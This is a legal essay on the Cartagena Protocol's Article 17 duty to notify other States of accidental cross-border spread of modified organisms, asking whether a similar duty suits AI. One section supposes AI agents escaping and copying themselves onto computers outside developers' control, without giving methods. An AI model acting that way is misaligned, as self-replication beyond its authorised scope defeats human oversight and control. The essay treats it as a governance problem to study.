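# The duty to notify other States when modified organisms cross borders by accident, and whether it suits self-copying AI

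## What the Cartagena Protocol covers and why it has a rule on accidents

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty about genetically modified plants, animals and microbes that cross national borders. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. It is a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Much of the text deals with planned shipments. For example, a country that is about to receive modified seed for its fields has a right to be told beforehand and to refuse it. Article 17 deals with accidental crossings. When a modified organism gets into the environment in one country and may reach others and do significant harm there, the first country's government must warn them and consult them about what to do.

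### What a living modified organism is

The Protocol covers "living modified organisms", a term a little narrower than the everyday "GMO". Article 3 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) defines a living modified organism as a living organism with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology.

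"Living" covers any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses and sterile organisms. "Modern biotechnology" covers laboratory work on DNA and other nucleic acids, such as splicing a gene from one species into another, and the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. The technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and it must not be one used in traditional breeding. A maize plant with a bacterial gene in it is therefore a living modified organism. A maize variety produced by ordinary crossing does not qualify, even if it is new, and neither does oil pressed from modified soybeans, because the oil is not alive.

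The requirement that the organism be alive matters a good deal for accidents because living things, unlike a chemical leaking from a tank, can multiply after they escape. A few fish or seeds can become many, so the number may still be growing when the State has to estimate it.

### Consent before a planned shipment

Under Article 1, the Protocol aims for an adequate level of protection in the transfer, handling and use of living modified organisms that may harm biological diversity. It also takes risks to human health into account and focuses particularly on movements across borders. Its main tool is a procedure called "advance informed agreement", which applies before the first intentional movement of a given organism into a country that will release it into its environment, for instance by sowing it.

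Under this procedure, the exporting Party (a Party is a State, or the European Union, that has bound itself to the Protocol) notifies the competent authority of the importing Party in writing, or makes the exporter do so, with a prescribed list of information. The importing Party has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. If it decides that the shipment needs its written consent, it has 270 days from receipt of the notice to answer, not counting time spent waiting for further information. It bases the answer on a risk assessment, and it can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A failure to answer does not count as consent. The importing Party can refuse even if the harm is scientifically uncertain, which is the most practical effect of the precautionary approach that Article 1 takes from the Rio Declaration of 1992.

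Organisms need no advance agreement if they are in transit through a country or going to contained use, meaning a laboratory or other facility that limits their contact with the outside. Grain for food, feed or processing follows a lighter procedure, in which a Party that approves it for domestic use announces the decision within 15 days on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's online exchange. These exemptions do not apply to Article 17, the rule on accidents, so a modified virus sent to a foreign laboratory without advance agreement is still covered if it gets out. The Protocol's rules on border crossings exclude only medicines for humans that other international agreements or organisations already deal with.

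### Crossings without an exporter

Each step of the consent procedure requires someone to intend the crossing. The treaty defines export and import as intentional movements, and an exporter as the person who arranges for an organism to be exported. If modified salmon escape from a sea cage and swim into a neighbouring country's waters, there is no exporter to file a notice, so the 90 days never begin. Once the fish have arrived, the neighbour can no longer decide whether to let them in, which is the decision the procedure exists to protect.

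Wind can also carry pollen over a land border, and insects can cross one on their own. Slower cases may be harder to notice. A modified crop can breed with a wild relative, and the offspring can spread across the border over several seasons, long after people have stopped watching the original field. In all these cases, requiring the neighbouring State's consent does not protect it. Prevention would still help, and if that fails, it would help the neighbour to learn of the spread early.

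Article 16(3) requires each Party to take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional transboundary movements, the Protocol's term for accidental border crossings. The only example it gives is a risk assessment before an organism's first release. Under a weaker duty in the same article, Parties must endeavour to ensure that every organism is observed for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time before it is put to its intended use. The Protocol largely leaves open what counts as "appropriate", so the strength of the duty to prevent accidental crossings depends heavily on each Party's own biosafety law.

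Article 17 takes over once something has got out. Its four paragraphs come to this:

- **Paragraph 1.** A Party that knows of a release under its jurisdiction which leads or may lead to an unintentional transboundary movement, with significant adverse effects likely in other States, must take appropriate measures to notify those States, the Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, international organisations, as soon as it knows.
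- **Paragraph 2.** Each Party must post on the Clearing-House, by the day the Protocol enters into force for it, the details of a point of contact that will receive such notifications.
- **Paragraph 3.** A notification should describe the organism and its estimated quantity, the circumstances and estimated date of the release, the organism's use, the possible harm and ways to manage it, and should give a contact for questions.
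- **Paragraph 4.** The State of origin, meaning the State under whose jurisdiction the release happened, must immediately consult the affected or potentially affected States, so that they can decide on a response and begin it, emergency measures included.

### How the article took shape

Article 17 is mostly about information and contains very little about repair. The drafting history partly explains this. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a record of the negotiations published in 2003 by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, follows each article through six working group meetings between 1996 and 1999. Lawyers at the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development compiled it mainly from official meeting documents, so it is good evidence of which proposals were introduced and dropped, but much weaker evidence of why.

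The core of the article met little resistance. Before the working group's second meeting, in May 1997, the African group, Norway and Malaysia all sent in draft text with a duty to inform affected countries immediately and a list of what to tell them. Norway's text also included consultations. Only Japan referred the matter to the parent Convention, which already had a general provision on warning other States. The chair's summary from that meeting contained the main elements and structure of the eventual article, nearly three years before adoption.

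Governments disagreed about what the State of origin should owe beyond a warning. For the third meeting, in October 1997, they sent in a wide spread of additions:

- Australia and Brazil wanted to cover known unintentional releases inside a country.
- Brazil also wanted a provision for a Party that merely suspected an organism had entered its territory.
- Malaysia asked for consideration of socio-economic needs and risks to agriculture.
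- Mexico wanted the rules on State responsibility for environmental damage to govern the whole matter.
- Peru held that after an accident the duty of immediate action lay with the insurer and the competent authorities.

At the fourth meeting, in February 1998, delegates merged the draft article on unintentional movements with the one on emergency measures. They agreed that the Protocol needed the provision and consolidated the text on what a notification should contain. They did not agree on what the State of origin would have to do, or on whether an affected Party could demand emergency assistance from that State.

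In August 1998, liability became an issue in the talks on the article. The resulting text dropped assistance with emergency measures, action at the expense of the State of origin to limit the damage and prevent further releases, and a passage on aquatic organisms. The timing suggests that liability probably caused these cuts, though this is not explicit in the record. It is hard to draft a duty to act at one's own expense while governments are still arguing over who is liable for what. Article 27 of the final treaty left liability to later negotiations. Article 25 still allows an affected Party to request removal at the expense of the State of origin after an *illegal* transboundary movement, meaning one that breaks the domestic rules by which a Party carries out the Protocol. The treaty has no equivalent for accidental movements that break no such rules.

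Delegates in 1998 also argued over whether to write "accident" or "unintentional release". The final text uses neither term. It refers to a "release" that leads to an "unintentional transboundary movement", so the crossing must be unintentional but the release need not be. This leaves room for a case in which somebody planted the organism on purpose but did not intend it to cross a border.

The working group's chair, Veit Koester of Denmark, made the last cuts in Cartagena in February 1999, when he wrote a compromise text for the whole treaty. He removed the references to socio-economic well-being and to products made from the organisms. He also removed the prevention of unintentional releases, which until then had been in this article as well. Prevention therefore now appears in Article 16, where a sub-group had inserted it at the August 1998 meeting.

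The Cartagena talks then broke down, and governments took almost another year to finish. Juan Mayr, the Colombian minister who led the final rounds, singled out the Protocol's scope, its treatment of commodity grain and its relationship to other international agreements as the essential issues. The accident rule, Article 17, was not among them, and the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reports no further dispute over it. Governments could agree fairly easily to tell each other about escapes, at least once the burdensome parts had been removed.

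### Who is bound

The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows 173 Parties as of 6 July 2026, including the European Union. Brazil, China, India, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom are also Parties. The number has not changed since Sierra Leone joined in 2020.

The missing countries matter more than the total suggests, because several of them grow and export modified crops on a large scale. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol on Liability*, the United States, Australia and Russia never signed. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed in 2000 or 2001 but have not ratified the Protocol, so it does not bind them either. Most of these countries helped to write it. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States negotiated as a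 bloc called the Miami Group, and the United States submitted text on which national office should receive accident notifications. Uruguay is the only member of the group that has become a Party, which it did in 2012.

The duty to notify binds only Parties to the Protocol, but it also protects non-Parties. For most purposes the Protocol counts only movements between Parties. For Article 17, the definition extends to movements between Parties and non-Parties, and a Party must notify affected "States" of either kind. If a modified organism escapes in Mexico, which is a Party, and threatens the United States, which is not, Mexico must notify the United States. Article 17 puts no duty on the United States if the escape happens there and threatens Mexico. It does not apply between the United States and Canada because neither is a Party.

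General international law may fill part of this gap. Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues argue in *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a 2003 legal commentary, that non-Parties must still notify and consult in such an emergency under customary law, the rules that bind States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. On this view, a non-Party must give the warning but need not follow Article 17's specific procedures. This seems reasonable, though it is the view of commentators and not a ruling. A government that had received no warning from a non-Party would have to prove that a general duty existed and was breached, without an agreed point of contact or an agreed list of what the warning should contain.

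### The question about AI

Computer programs can also turn up in a country to which nobody sent them. A trained AI model consists of *model weights*, a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools that let it act on computers and websites over many steps. An *AI escape* occurs when an agent acts on outside computers where its developer did not mean it to act. *Self-copying* means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on a computer that its developer does not control. Such a copy has no exporter, may be in another country before anyone notices, and may make further copies there. Whether States should have a duty like the one in Article 17 to warn each other about such copies, and whether that duty could work, depends on how closely AI escapes resemble escapes of modified organisms and on how well the duty has worked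 for organisms.

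## When the duty to notify arises

Under paragraph 1 of Article 17, the duty to notify arises only when a Party knows of a release under its jurisdiction that may lead to an accidental crossing likely to cause harm abroad. The State of origin first judges whether these conditions are met, and Article 17 names no outside body that could make that judgement instead.

To see how the conditions apply, suppose a company keeps 40,000 modified salmon in sea cages 30 kilometres from a border. The fish carry an extra growth gene and can breed. Both countries are Parties, and wild salmon spawn in the neighbouring country's rivers. On Monday night a storm tears one of the nets. On Wednesday the company's staff count the stock and find 12,000 fish missing. On Friday the company tells the fisheries ministry.

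The Protocol does not define most of the words in the trigger. Mackenzie and colleagues go through them in some detail in their 2003 guide, published by the conservation union IUCN. They do not claim that their interpretation is authoritative, and they leave room for the Parties to agree on their own. The Parties did so in 2016 for the word "unintentional".

### What a State has to know

The duty under Article 17 starts when the Party knows of the release. On Wednesday the company knows about the missing salmon but the State does not, so the State does not yet have to notify anyone. From Friday it probably does. The article does not specify which official has to know. The fisheries ministry may have no role in biosafety, but a government could hardly claim not to know just because the news went to the wrong ministry.

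The gap between Wednesday and Friday depends on domestic law. Article 2 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* requires each Party to take the legal, administrative and other measures it needs to carry out its obligations. A rule that fish farms must report escapes within a few hours would be one such measure. Article 17 itself places no duty or deadline on the company. Without a reporting rule, the State may learn of an escape late or never.

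What the ministry has to know is less clear. On Friday it knows that fish are gone, but not whether they will cross the border or do any harm there. In the official text on the website of the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the notice is due "as soon as the Party knows of the above situation", and that situation includes the likely harm. A ministry could read this as allowing it to wait until its biologists have reached a view. But the same paragraph ties the duty to when the Party "knows of an occurrence", which suggests that knowing about the escape is enough and that the rest is a question of fact.

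The second reading makes more sense for a warning, because the fish are probably easiest to catch in the first days, and a State that waits for a firm finding of harm may send its notice after they have scattered. Still, a State that would rather wait can find support in the wording.

### Whether a State can avoid knowing by not looking

Now suppose the ministry never inspects fish farms and has never asked them to report escapes. The company doesn't report the escape, so the ministry doesn't learn of it.

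The State has a fair defence based on the treaty's wording. The drafters wrote only "knows", when they could have written "knows or ought to know" to cover careless ignorance. They had also considered what knowledge should trigger responsibility. The negotiating record of the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity shows that the draft before the February 1998 meeting dealt with this question.

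The IUCN guide interprets "when it knows" more strictly. Under general international law, States have a continuing duty to prevent harm across borders, from the planning of an activity through its operation. The guide says the phrase has to fit with that duty, so Parties must take all appropriate measures to monitor what people do with modified organisms. It adds that the facts of a case may allow others to infer that a State knew. If anglers had been landing modified salmon for a month and the local papers had reported it, few people would believe a ministry that said it did not know.

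The inference from facts helps only against a State that knew and denies it. If the State really did not know, the neighbour has to rely on the duty to monitor. A breach of that duty looks more like a breach of Article 16, on managing risks and preventing accidental crossings, or of the general duties in Article 2, than a breach of Article 17. So a State that does not monitor can probably escape the duty to notify, though it may still be responsible for failing to monitor. That does not help the neighbour much, because it can only bring a legal complaint after the event and has missed the warning it needed at the time.

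Some States do not check for modified organisms because they lack the means. An official can count missing salmon, but usually needs a laboratory to tell whether a maize plant or a fish in a river carries a foreign gene. Laboratory staff need to know which stretch of DNA to search for, and they need a sample of the modified organism to check that their test works. In *Article 17* (2014), a statement to that year's meeting of the Parties on behalf of several civil society groups, the environmental organisation Ecoropa asked governments to make developers supply such samples.

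According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *What has been done on Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures*, the Parties later encouraged each other, at their ninth meeting, to require the responsible operator to provide reference materials for laboratory work, or access to them. They also acknowledged that some Parties lack fully working biosafety systems and that this may limit their ability to carry out Article 17.

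The IUCN guide had raised the same difficulty in 2003, but left open whether a developing country should meet the same standard of knowledge as a country with an advanced biotechnology sector. A lower standard would be fairer to poorer countries, but their neighbours, which are often poor too, could count on less warning. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a government cannot monitor or has chosen not to.

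### The occurrence, the release and the border

The IUCN guide gives three examples of an "occurrence": an accidental release, a failure in the measures meant to control a risk, and the discovery that an organism has spread unexpectedly inside the country. The torn net fits either of the first two. The third goes a little beyond the text of Article 17, which refers to an occurrence "resulting in a release", whereas an unexpected spread comes after one. It is still a sensible reading, because otherwise the duty could never arise for a crop that people planted on purpose and that later turned up where nobody expected it.

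According to the guide, planting the crop is not in itself an occurrence unless somebody has already identified that the release may lead to an unintentional crossing. This exception is important for gene drives, discussed below.

The occurrence must be under the Party's jurisdiction, which covers its land territory, its territorial sea, its continental shelf, its exclusive economic zone (the waters in which a coastal State controls fishing and other resources), and ships and aircraft registered with it. The salmon cages therefore count even if they are well offshore. If a company from one country runs a fish farm in another, the country where the farm is located must give the warning.

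Article 14 of the parent Convention is broader. It requires States to notify others of danger that originates under their "jurisdiction or control", including danger in areas that belong to no State. Article 17 of the Protocol does not mention control or cover effects on the high seas. If the salmon swim into the open ocean and stay there, Article 17 does not require the State of origin to notify anyone, although the Convention's general duty may.

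The Protocol doesn't define "release" either, but it defines the opposite, contained use, which requires both a physical structure and specific measures that effectively limit contact with the outside. On that basis, a release is the event that ends or bypasses those limits. Modified fish in a well-sealed indoor tank are in contained use. A net in the sea is a harder case, since water, parasites and sometimes young fish pass through it, and one could argue that the release took place when the company stocked the cage. It makes little difference here whether the release happened on purpose in the autumn or by accident on Monday, because the storm is what made it possible for the fish to reach the border.

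The crossing itself need only be possible, because the duty applies to a release that "may lead" to one. According to the guide, this possibility can sometimes be presumed when the organisms are close to the border, such as strong swimmers 30 kilometres away. In other cases it is hard to establish, and the guide suggests that gaps in knowledge about how far an organism can spread may call for the precautionary approach, which here would mean warning other States before the crossing is certain. The State may already have assessed the chance of an accidental crossing, since the guide treats this as part of the risk assessment before a first release, which Article 16(3) mentions. A government with such an assessment on file would find it hard to claim that it had not considered a crossing.

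The organism must also be a living modified organism, and States do not always agree on what that includes. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *What has been done on Compliance* records a concern within the Protocol's Compliance Committee, which reviews whether Parties meet their obligations. Parties were interpreting the definition differently, and their laws differed on new techniques such as genome editing, which changes an organism's DNA at a chosen place. If one State counts an edited salmon as a living modified organism and its neighbour does not, the duty to notify may depend on which of the two States the salmon escapes from.

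### How likely and how serious the harm must be

The harm condition narrows the duty most. Under Article 17, it is enough that the organism "may" cross a border, but significant adverse effects on biological diversity or its sustainable use must be "likely", taking into account risks to human health as well. A small chance of serious harm would not obviously qualify, even though a neighbouring State might well want to hear about an escape in that case.

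The IUCN guide takes its explanation of "significant" from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that develops and codifies international law. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The parent Convention's duty to warn depends on "imminent or grave danger or damage", and it applies only "as far as possible and as appropriate". Article 17 sets a lower threshold and omits that qualification.

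Economic loss alone does not trigger the duty to notify. If farmers lose an export market because buyers find traces of an unapproved gene in their maize, no duty arises when the effect on biological diversity is negligible, however large the loss. The guide lists Article 17 among the provisions under which Parties might take socio-economic considerations into account, but only considerations that stem from an impact on biological diversity. An example would be a fishing community that lost its income because modified salmon had displaced wild ones.

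Whether the salmon are likely to cause significant harm depends on details that a ministry may not yet have. If the fish are fertile and wild salmon are about to spawn, the two may interbreed, and the growth gene could enter the wild population. Sterile fish, which the Protocol also covers, could compete for food with wild fish for a season or two but would leave no offspring, so the case for significant harm would be much weaker. The risk also depends on how many fish survive and how large the wild population is in the neighbour's rivers.

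Much of the information needed to estimate harm is held by the neighbouring State, which does not yet know about the escape. An organism's effects depend partly on the environment it enters, so an assessment made for one environment may not hold for another. Article 17 leaves the decision whether to notify to the State of origin, which may know little about the neighbour's environment and has to estimate the harm there before it has spoken to anyone in that country.

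The guide again applies the precautionary approach, so a State that cannot tell whether the threshold has been crossed should lean towards giving a warning, especially near centres of origin and of genetic diversity. These are regions where people first domesticated a crop or where many of its varieties and wild relatives still grow, such as Mexico for maize. This is reasonable policy, and Article 1 of the Protocol gives it some support, but it is harder to defend as a reading of the word "likely". A State that had assessed the risk and honestly put the chance of harm at one in ten could argue that it had no uncertainty to resolve and that one in ten is not likely.

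A government that prefers not to warn other States therefore has a respectable argument in many cases, which may partly explain why such warnings have been rare.

### What the Parties settled in 2016

The Protocol does not define "unintentional transboundary movement", and for more than a decade Parties had to work out for themselves how it related to the "illegal" movements in Article 25. Under that article, an affected Party can request the organism's removal, which may mean taking it back or destroying it. Each Party must also adopt measures to prevent illegal movements and, where appropriate, penalise them. It must post information about cases that concern it on the Biosafety Clearing-House. Article 25 applies whether or not harm is likely and, unlike Article 17, requires no immediate warning or consultation.

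A government that found stray modified plants near its border thus needed to know which article applied. In 2014, Decision BS-VII/10, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)*, invited governments to submit views on the difference and asked the Secretariat to compile them for the Compliance Committee, with suggested clarifications. Ecoropa pointed to a Compliance Committee recommendation to clarify the two terms and added, "Due diligence needs a high standard!" It presumably worried that a loose definition of accidents would excuse careless operators and regulators.

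Specialists from laboratories that detect modified organisms then drafted definitions of both terms at a workshop, according to IISD (2015), an institute that reports on environmental negotiations. IISD also reported that the Compliance Committee had decided to develop its own clarification. The Parties adopted the final wording in Cancún in December 2016 as decision CP-VIII/16, *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2016). Under a footnote, this wording replaces all earlier drafts, including the committee's.

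Under the decision, an illegal movement is one that someone carries out in violation of the domestic measures "the Party concerned" uses to implement the Protocol. An unintentional movement is one in which the organism "has inadvertently crossed the national borders of a Party" where it was released.

Whether a crossing is illegal depends on domestic law, and whether it is unintentional depends on what people meant to happen. A single crossing can meet both definitions, and then both articles apply.

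| Event | Unintentional? | Illegal? | Warning due under Article 17? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm frees salmon from a farm that has followed its permit | Yes | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| A storm frees salmon from a farm that never had a permit | Yes | Arguably | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| A trader smuggles seed that he knows to be modified | No | Yes | No |
| A farmer carries seed across the border without knowing that it is modified | Arguably | Yes, if the law requires approval | Doubtful |

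The unlicensed farm is only arguably a case of illegal movement because the definition refers to a movement "carried out" in breach of the rules, and the company broke the law by keeping the fish, not by moving them. A State that wanted the fish removed at its neighbour's expense would argue that permits are required partly to prevent such crossings, so fish that cross from an unlicensed farm do so in breach of that requirement. The neighbour would reply that the permit law regulates farms, not movement across borders.

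The second half of the definition of an unintentional movement repeats the harm threshold by providing that Article 17 applies to such movements "only if" the organism is likely to have significant adverse effects in the affected or potentially affected States. An accidental crossing that is unlikely to have such effects is still an unintentional movement, but it creates no duty to notify. This ruled out the broader view that every accidental crossing requires notice. The definition also makes it a little clearer that the harm to biological diversity must occur in the other States. In the treaty's own text, "in such States" comes directly after human health and could refer to that alone.

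The definition is narrower than the treaty in that it describes an organism that "has" crossed a border, while Article 17 also applies to a release that "may lead" to a crossing. States still cannot wait until the organism arrives to notify others, because the definition also mentions "potentially affected" States, and elsewhere in the decision the Parties refer to a release that "leads or may lead" to a movement.

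The decision does not amend the Protocol either. The Parties called the definitions "operational", considered it appropriate to use them to help carry out the Protocol, and encouraged each other to apply them in national reports. A tribunal would probably still give the definitions weight, since the Parties adopted them together.

### Smuggled seed

A trader buys modified cotton seed in a country that grows it commercially and knowingly drives it into a country that has not approved it. The crossing is illegal under the second country's rules, but it is intentional, so Article 17 does not apply, even if the cotton is likely to breed with wild relatives and do serious damage. The second country can still turn to Article 25. Whether the first country must take the seed back is open to dispute, because it may have broken no rule itself.

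The IUCN guide complicates this, because it lists local informal trade, errors in handling shipments and illegal activities among the causes of unintentional movements. Defining "unintentional" from the State's point of view, as any crossing that its authorities did not authorise, could explain the list but is too broad. Almost every illegal movement would then be unintentional, which would leave little of the distinction that the Parties drew in 2016.

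A narrower explanation is better. Two cousins on either side of a border may swap seed, as their parents did, without knowing that some of it now carries a foreign gene. They intend to move the seed but not a modified organism, and "inadvertently" describes this fairly well.

Even then, the other conditions for notification fit the case badly. Article 17 requires a release that leads to the crossing, and the 2016 definition refers to the borders of the Party where the organism was released. Cotton in a field in the first country has been in the environment there, but the seed crossed the border through a sale or a gift, neither of which is a release. The first country's government would also have to know about the exchange, and it is hard to see how it would.

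Once someone sows the seed, the second country has a release under its own jurisdiction. If its inspectors find the field, and pollen or seeds from it may reach a third country and are likely to do significant harm there, the second country must warn the third. It has this duty even though it never approved or wanted the crop, because Article 17 bases the duty on where the release occurred, regardless of fault.

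### Mosquitoes released to spread

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more offspring than ordinary heredity allows. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on one at random, so a modified gene on only one of a pair of chromosomes reaches about half of the offspring. The usual kind of engineered drive carries instructions for a molecular tool that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that has the drive, so both chromosomes end up with it. Nearly all of the offspring then inherit the drive, and the same process repeats in them.

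A small release can therefore spread a drive through much of a population. Suppose mosquitoes mate at random, the copying never fails and the drive does not harm the insects. A mosquito can then pass on a copy of the gene without the drive only if it inherited such a copy from both parents. So if a share *q* of the gene copies in the population carries the drive, the share without it falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)² in one generation. A drive that starts in 1 per cent of the copies reaches more than a quarter of them after five generations and 92 per cent after eight. Real drives spread less effectively, because the copying sometimes fails, resistance can evolve, and a drive designed to shrink a population harms its carriers. But the arithmetic shows why developers would expect a successful drive to move through connected mosquito populations, which extend across borders.

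A government might release modified mosquitoes to fight malaria, expecting them to reach a neighbouring country within a few years. Article 17 also covers deliberate releases, but it is hard to say whether a crossing that the government expected can be "inadvertent".

A crossing that was foreseen can arguably still count as unintentional. The IUCN guide treats the deliberateness of the border crossing as the key element, and accepts that a deliberate release may lead to an unintentional crossing. Foreseeing a crossing is also different from intending it. A farmer who plants modified maize beside a border may know that some pollen will drift over, yet prefer that it did not. The Protocol's structure also supports this reading. Its consent procedure relies on an exporter who arranges a shipment, and mosquitoes that fly across a border have no exporter. If a foreseen crossing did not count as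 unintentional, the neighbouring State might get neither a request for consent nor a warning, which would be odd in a treaty meant to protect it.

The opposite reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "inadvertently", which is without meaning to or without noticing. A health ministry that has modelled and budgeted for the spread of its mosquitoes knows that they will cross the border. It may also want them to cross, since a malaria programme that stops at the border will keep receiving unmodified mosquitoes from the other side. On this view the movement is intentional, and the neighbour can claim more than a warning. It can argue that the ministry has in effect arranged an export and must obtain consent first, as it would for a crate of the same insects. The argument is weak because treating the release of mosquitoes that are known to fly across the border as arranging their export stretches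 the treaty's idea of an exporter.

The 2016 definition does not settle which of the two readings is correct. It applies "has inadvertently crossed" to the organism, but a mosquito cannot intend to cross a border, so "inadvertently" must refer to somebody else's state of mind. The definition does not specify whose. The first reading seems stronger where spread is a side effect that the releasing State would rather avoid, and the second where spread is the purpose of the programme, though a government could describe the same programme either way.

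Even if Article 17 applies, it gives the neighbour limited help. The duty arises from an occurrence that results in a release, so on the wording a State need not give notice until the mosquitoes are out, when it is too late to recapture them. According to the guide, where a State has identified in advance that a planned release may lead to an unintentional crossing, customary international law "would appear" to require it to consult potentially affected States beforehand. For a gene drive, that consultation would help the neighbour far more than the notice, but the duty to consult rests on a hedged reading of general law, not on the text of Article 17.

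The harm condition is also a problem here. A government that approves a release will normally have a risk assessment behind it. The Secretariat's guidance on such assessments, which IISD (2016) reported on, has a part on modified mosquitoes, but it is voluntary. If the assessment had found significant harm likely, the government would presumably not have approved the release. The government can therefore cite the assessment to support the view that it has nothing to notify.

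The neighbour can object that the assessment covered the wrong place, because the neighbour's wetlands have different species and different mosquito predators. It can also argue that Article 17 refers only to adverse effects and does not offset them against benefits, so fewer malaria cases would not cancel out damage to an ecosystem. Both objections are sound, but the neighbour can raise them in time only if it already knows that the release is coming.

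## What must be notified, to whom and how fast

Article 17 obliges States to warn each other, but the operator, the person or company in control of the organism, is usually the first to notice an escape. The warning therefore goes from the operator to its own government and then to other governments, and the Protocol regulates only the second step.

In the salmon example, the company found the loss on Wednesday and reported it on Friday. If an escaped salmon swam 15 kilometres a day towards the border 30 kilometres away, it would cross on Wednesday night, well before the ministry knew of the loss.

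### From the operator to its own government

Under paragraph 1, a Party must "take appropriate measures to notify", which is slightly weaker than a plain duty to notify. The IUCN guide treats this as a duty of due diligence, so each Party may choose its own measures as long as it gives notice immediately after a known incident.

For planned shipments, Article 8 of the Protocol requires the exporting Party to make the exporter legally responsible for accurate information. Article 17 has no such provision for operators, so a company's careless count of missing fish could go straight into the warning to foreign governments.

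The European Union's rules for both steps are spread over three laws. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, mostly in laboratories and factories. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers modified organisms that people release on purpose, such as crops in a field trial, or put on the market. *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003) brings the Protocol's rules on border crossings into EU law.

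| Provision | Who must act | When | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2009/41/EC, Article 14(1) | The "user", who is responsible for the contained use | Immediately | The competent authority |
| Article 14(2) of the same directive | The Member State | Immediately | Other Member States that the accident could affect |
| Article 15(1) of the same directive | The Member State | As soon as possible | The European Commission, the EU's executive |
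| Directive 2001/18/EC, Article 8(1), on approved trials | The "notifier", who applied for consent | Immediately | The competent authority |
| Article 20(2) of the same directive, on marketed organisms | The notifier | Immediately | The competent authority |
| Article 4(5) of the same directive, on unauthorised releases | The Member State | No deadline | Its public, the Commission and other Member States |
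| Regulation 1946/2003, Article 14(2) | The Member State | Without delay, once it is aware | The public, the Commission, all Member States and everyone on the Protocol's list |

A directive requires Member States to pass national laws that achieve a set result, so an operator's binding duty to report comes from the law of the country where it works. The regulation applies directly. The EU is a Party to the Protocol alongside its Member States, and the Protocol leaves open which of them must send the warning. The regulation assigns that duty to the Member State with jurisdiction over the release.

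The threshold for a laboratory report is lower than the one in Article 17 of the Protocol. Under the contained-use directive, an accident is a significant and unintended release that "could present" an immediate or delayed hazard, whereas Article 17 applies only when significant harm is likely. The lower threshold seems sensible for a first report, because a laboratory manager is poorly placed to estimate harm in another country. The user must report the circumstances, the identity and quantities of the micro-organisms, the measures taken, and whatever the authority needs to assess the effects.

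If a failure of containment could lead to serious danger outside the premises, under EU rules the authorities must ensure that an emergency plan exists before the work starts. They must also give the other Member States concerned the same information about the plan that they give their own nationals. A neighbour inside the EU may therefore know about a dangerous laboratory before anything escapes from it, whereas Article 17 has no equivalent requirement.

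Modified salmon fit badly into this scheme. The contained-use directive covers only micro-organisms, which include viruses and cultured cells but not fish. The deliberate-release directive covers intentional introductions without specific containment measures. If the authorities had treated stocking the sea cage as a deliberate release and consented to it, the torn net would probably count as an "unintended change" under Article 8. The company would then have had to report it by Wednesday, or on Tuesday if the staff could already see the tear. If the authorities had treated the cage as containment, neither directive would clearly oblige the company to report the escape. National law might, and the regulation would still bind the State once it became aware of the escape.

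Great Britain kept the 2003 regulation in amended form after the United Kingdom left the EU. The duty there begins when one office, the focal point for Great Britain, becomes aware of a release, and that office must also inform the other States. This makes it clear who sends the warning. But on a literal reading, the domestic duty would not begin until the focal point knew of an escape, even if a fisheries official already did, so the rule depends on officials passing the news on quickly.

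Bangladesh is also a Party, and its government's *Emergency Response Procedures for GMOs in Bangladesh* (2018) include a part on reporting incidents. The procedures treat unintentional release into the environment separately from emergencies involving trials, food, feed and processing.

### From one government to another

The Protocol does not specify who must send the warning once the ministry knows. According to the IUCN guide, a Party may give the task to its national focal point (which deals with the Protocol's Secretariat), a competent national authority (which carries out the Protocol's administrative work), or its point of contact under Article 17.

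The rule on who receives the warning is firmer, because paragraph 2 requires each Party to name a point of contact in advance. Without one, a ministry with urgent news would have to find out which office of a foreign government deals with modified fish. Negotiators chose the term "point of contact" in 1998 to distinguish this role from the focal point and the competent authority. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) also lists naming a point of contact as a separate task for new Parties in its training material on the Biosafety Clearing-House. The same office can still fill more than one of these roles.

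*Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Article 17 National Focal Points* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024) is the official list of these contacts. Its entries for Albania and Angola each name an individual official in the ministry responsible for the environment. A named official is quick to reach at work, but may be on holiday or have changed jobs. Article 17 does not require anyone to answer at night, or Parties to update their entries. Article 19 requires Parties to report "forthwith" any changes to the focal points and competent authorities it covers, so the updating rule is weaker for the contact that matters most in an emergency.

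Paragraph 1 requires the State of origin both to notify every affected or potentially affected State and to post the news on the Clearing-House. The post does not replace direct notification, because a foreign government would find it only if somebody there looked. The post is more useful for States that the State of origin has not thought of, such as a country further along the coast.

The point of contact who receives warnings may not be able to publish one in the Clearing-House. *BCH Importance to CPB*, an introduction to the Clearing-House, lists three kinds of user who can manage a government's records there: its focal point for the Clearing-House, its focal point for the Protocol, and other users it has authorised. A point of contact with none of these roles would have to ask a colleague who has one to publish the warning.

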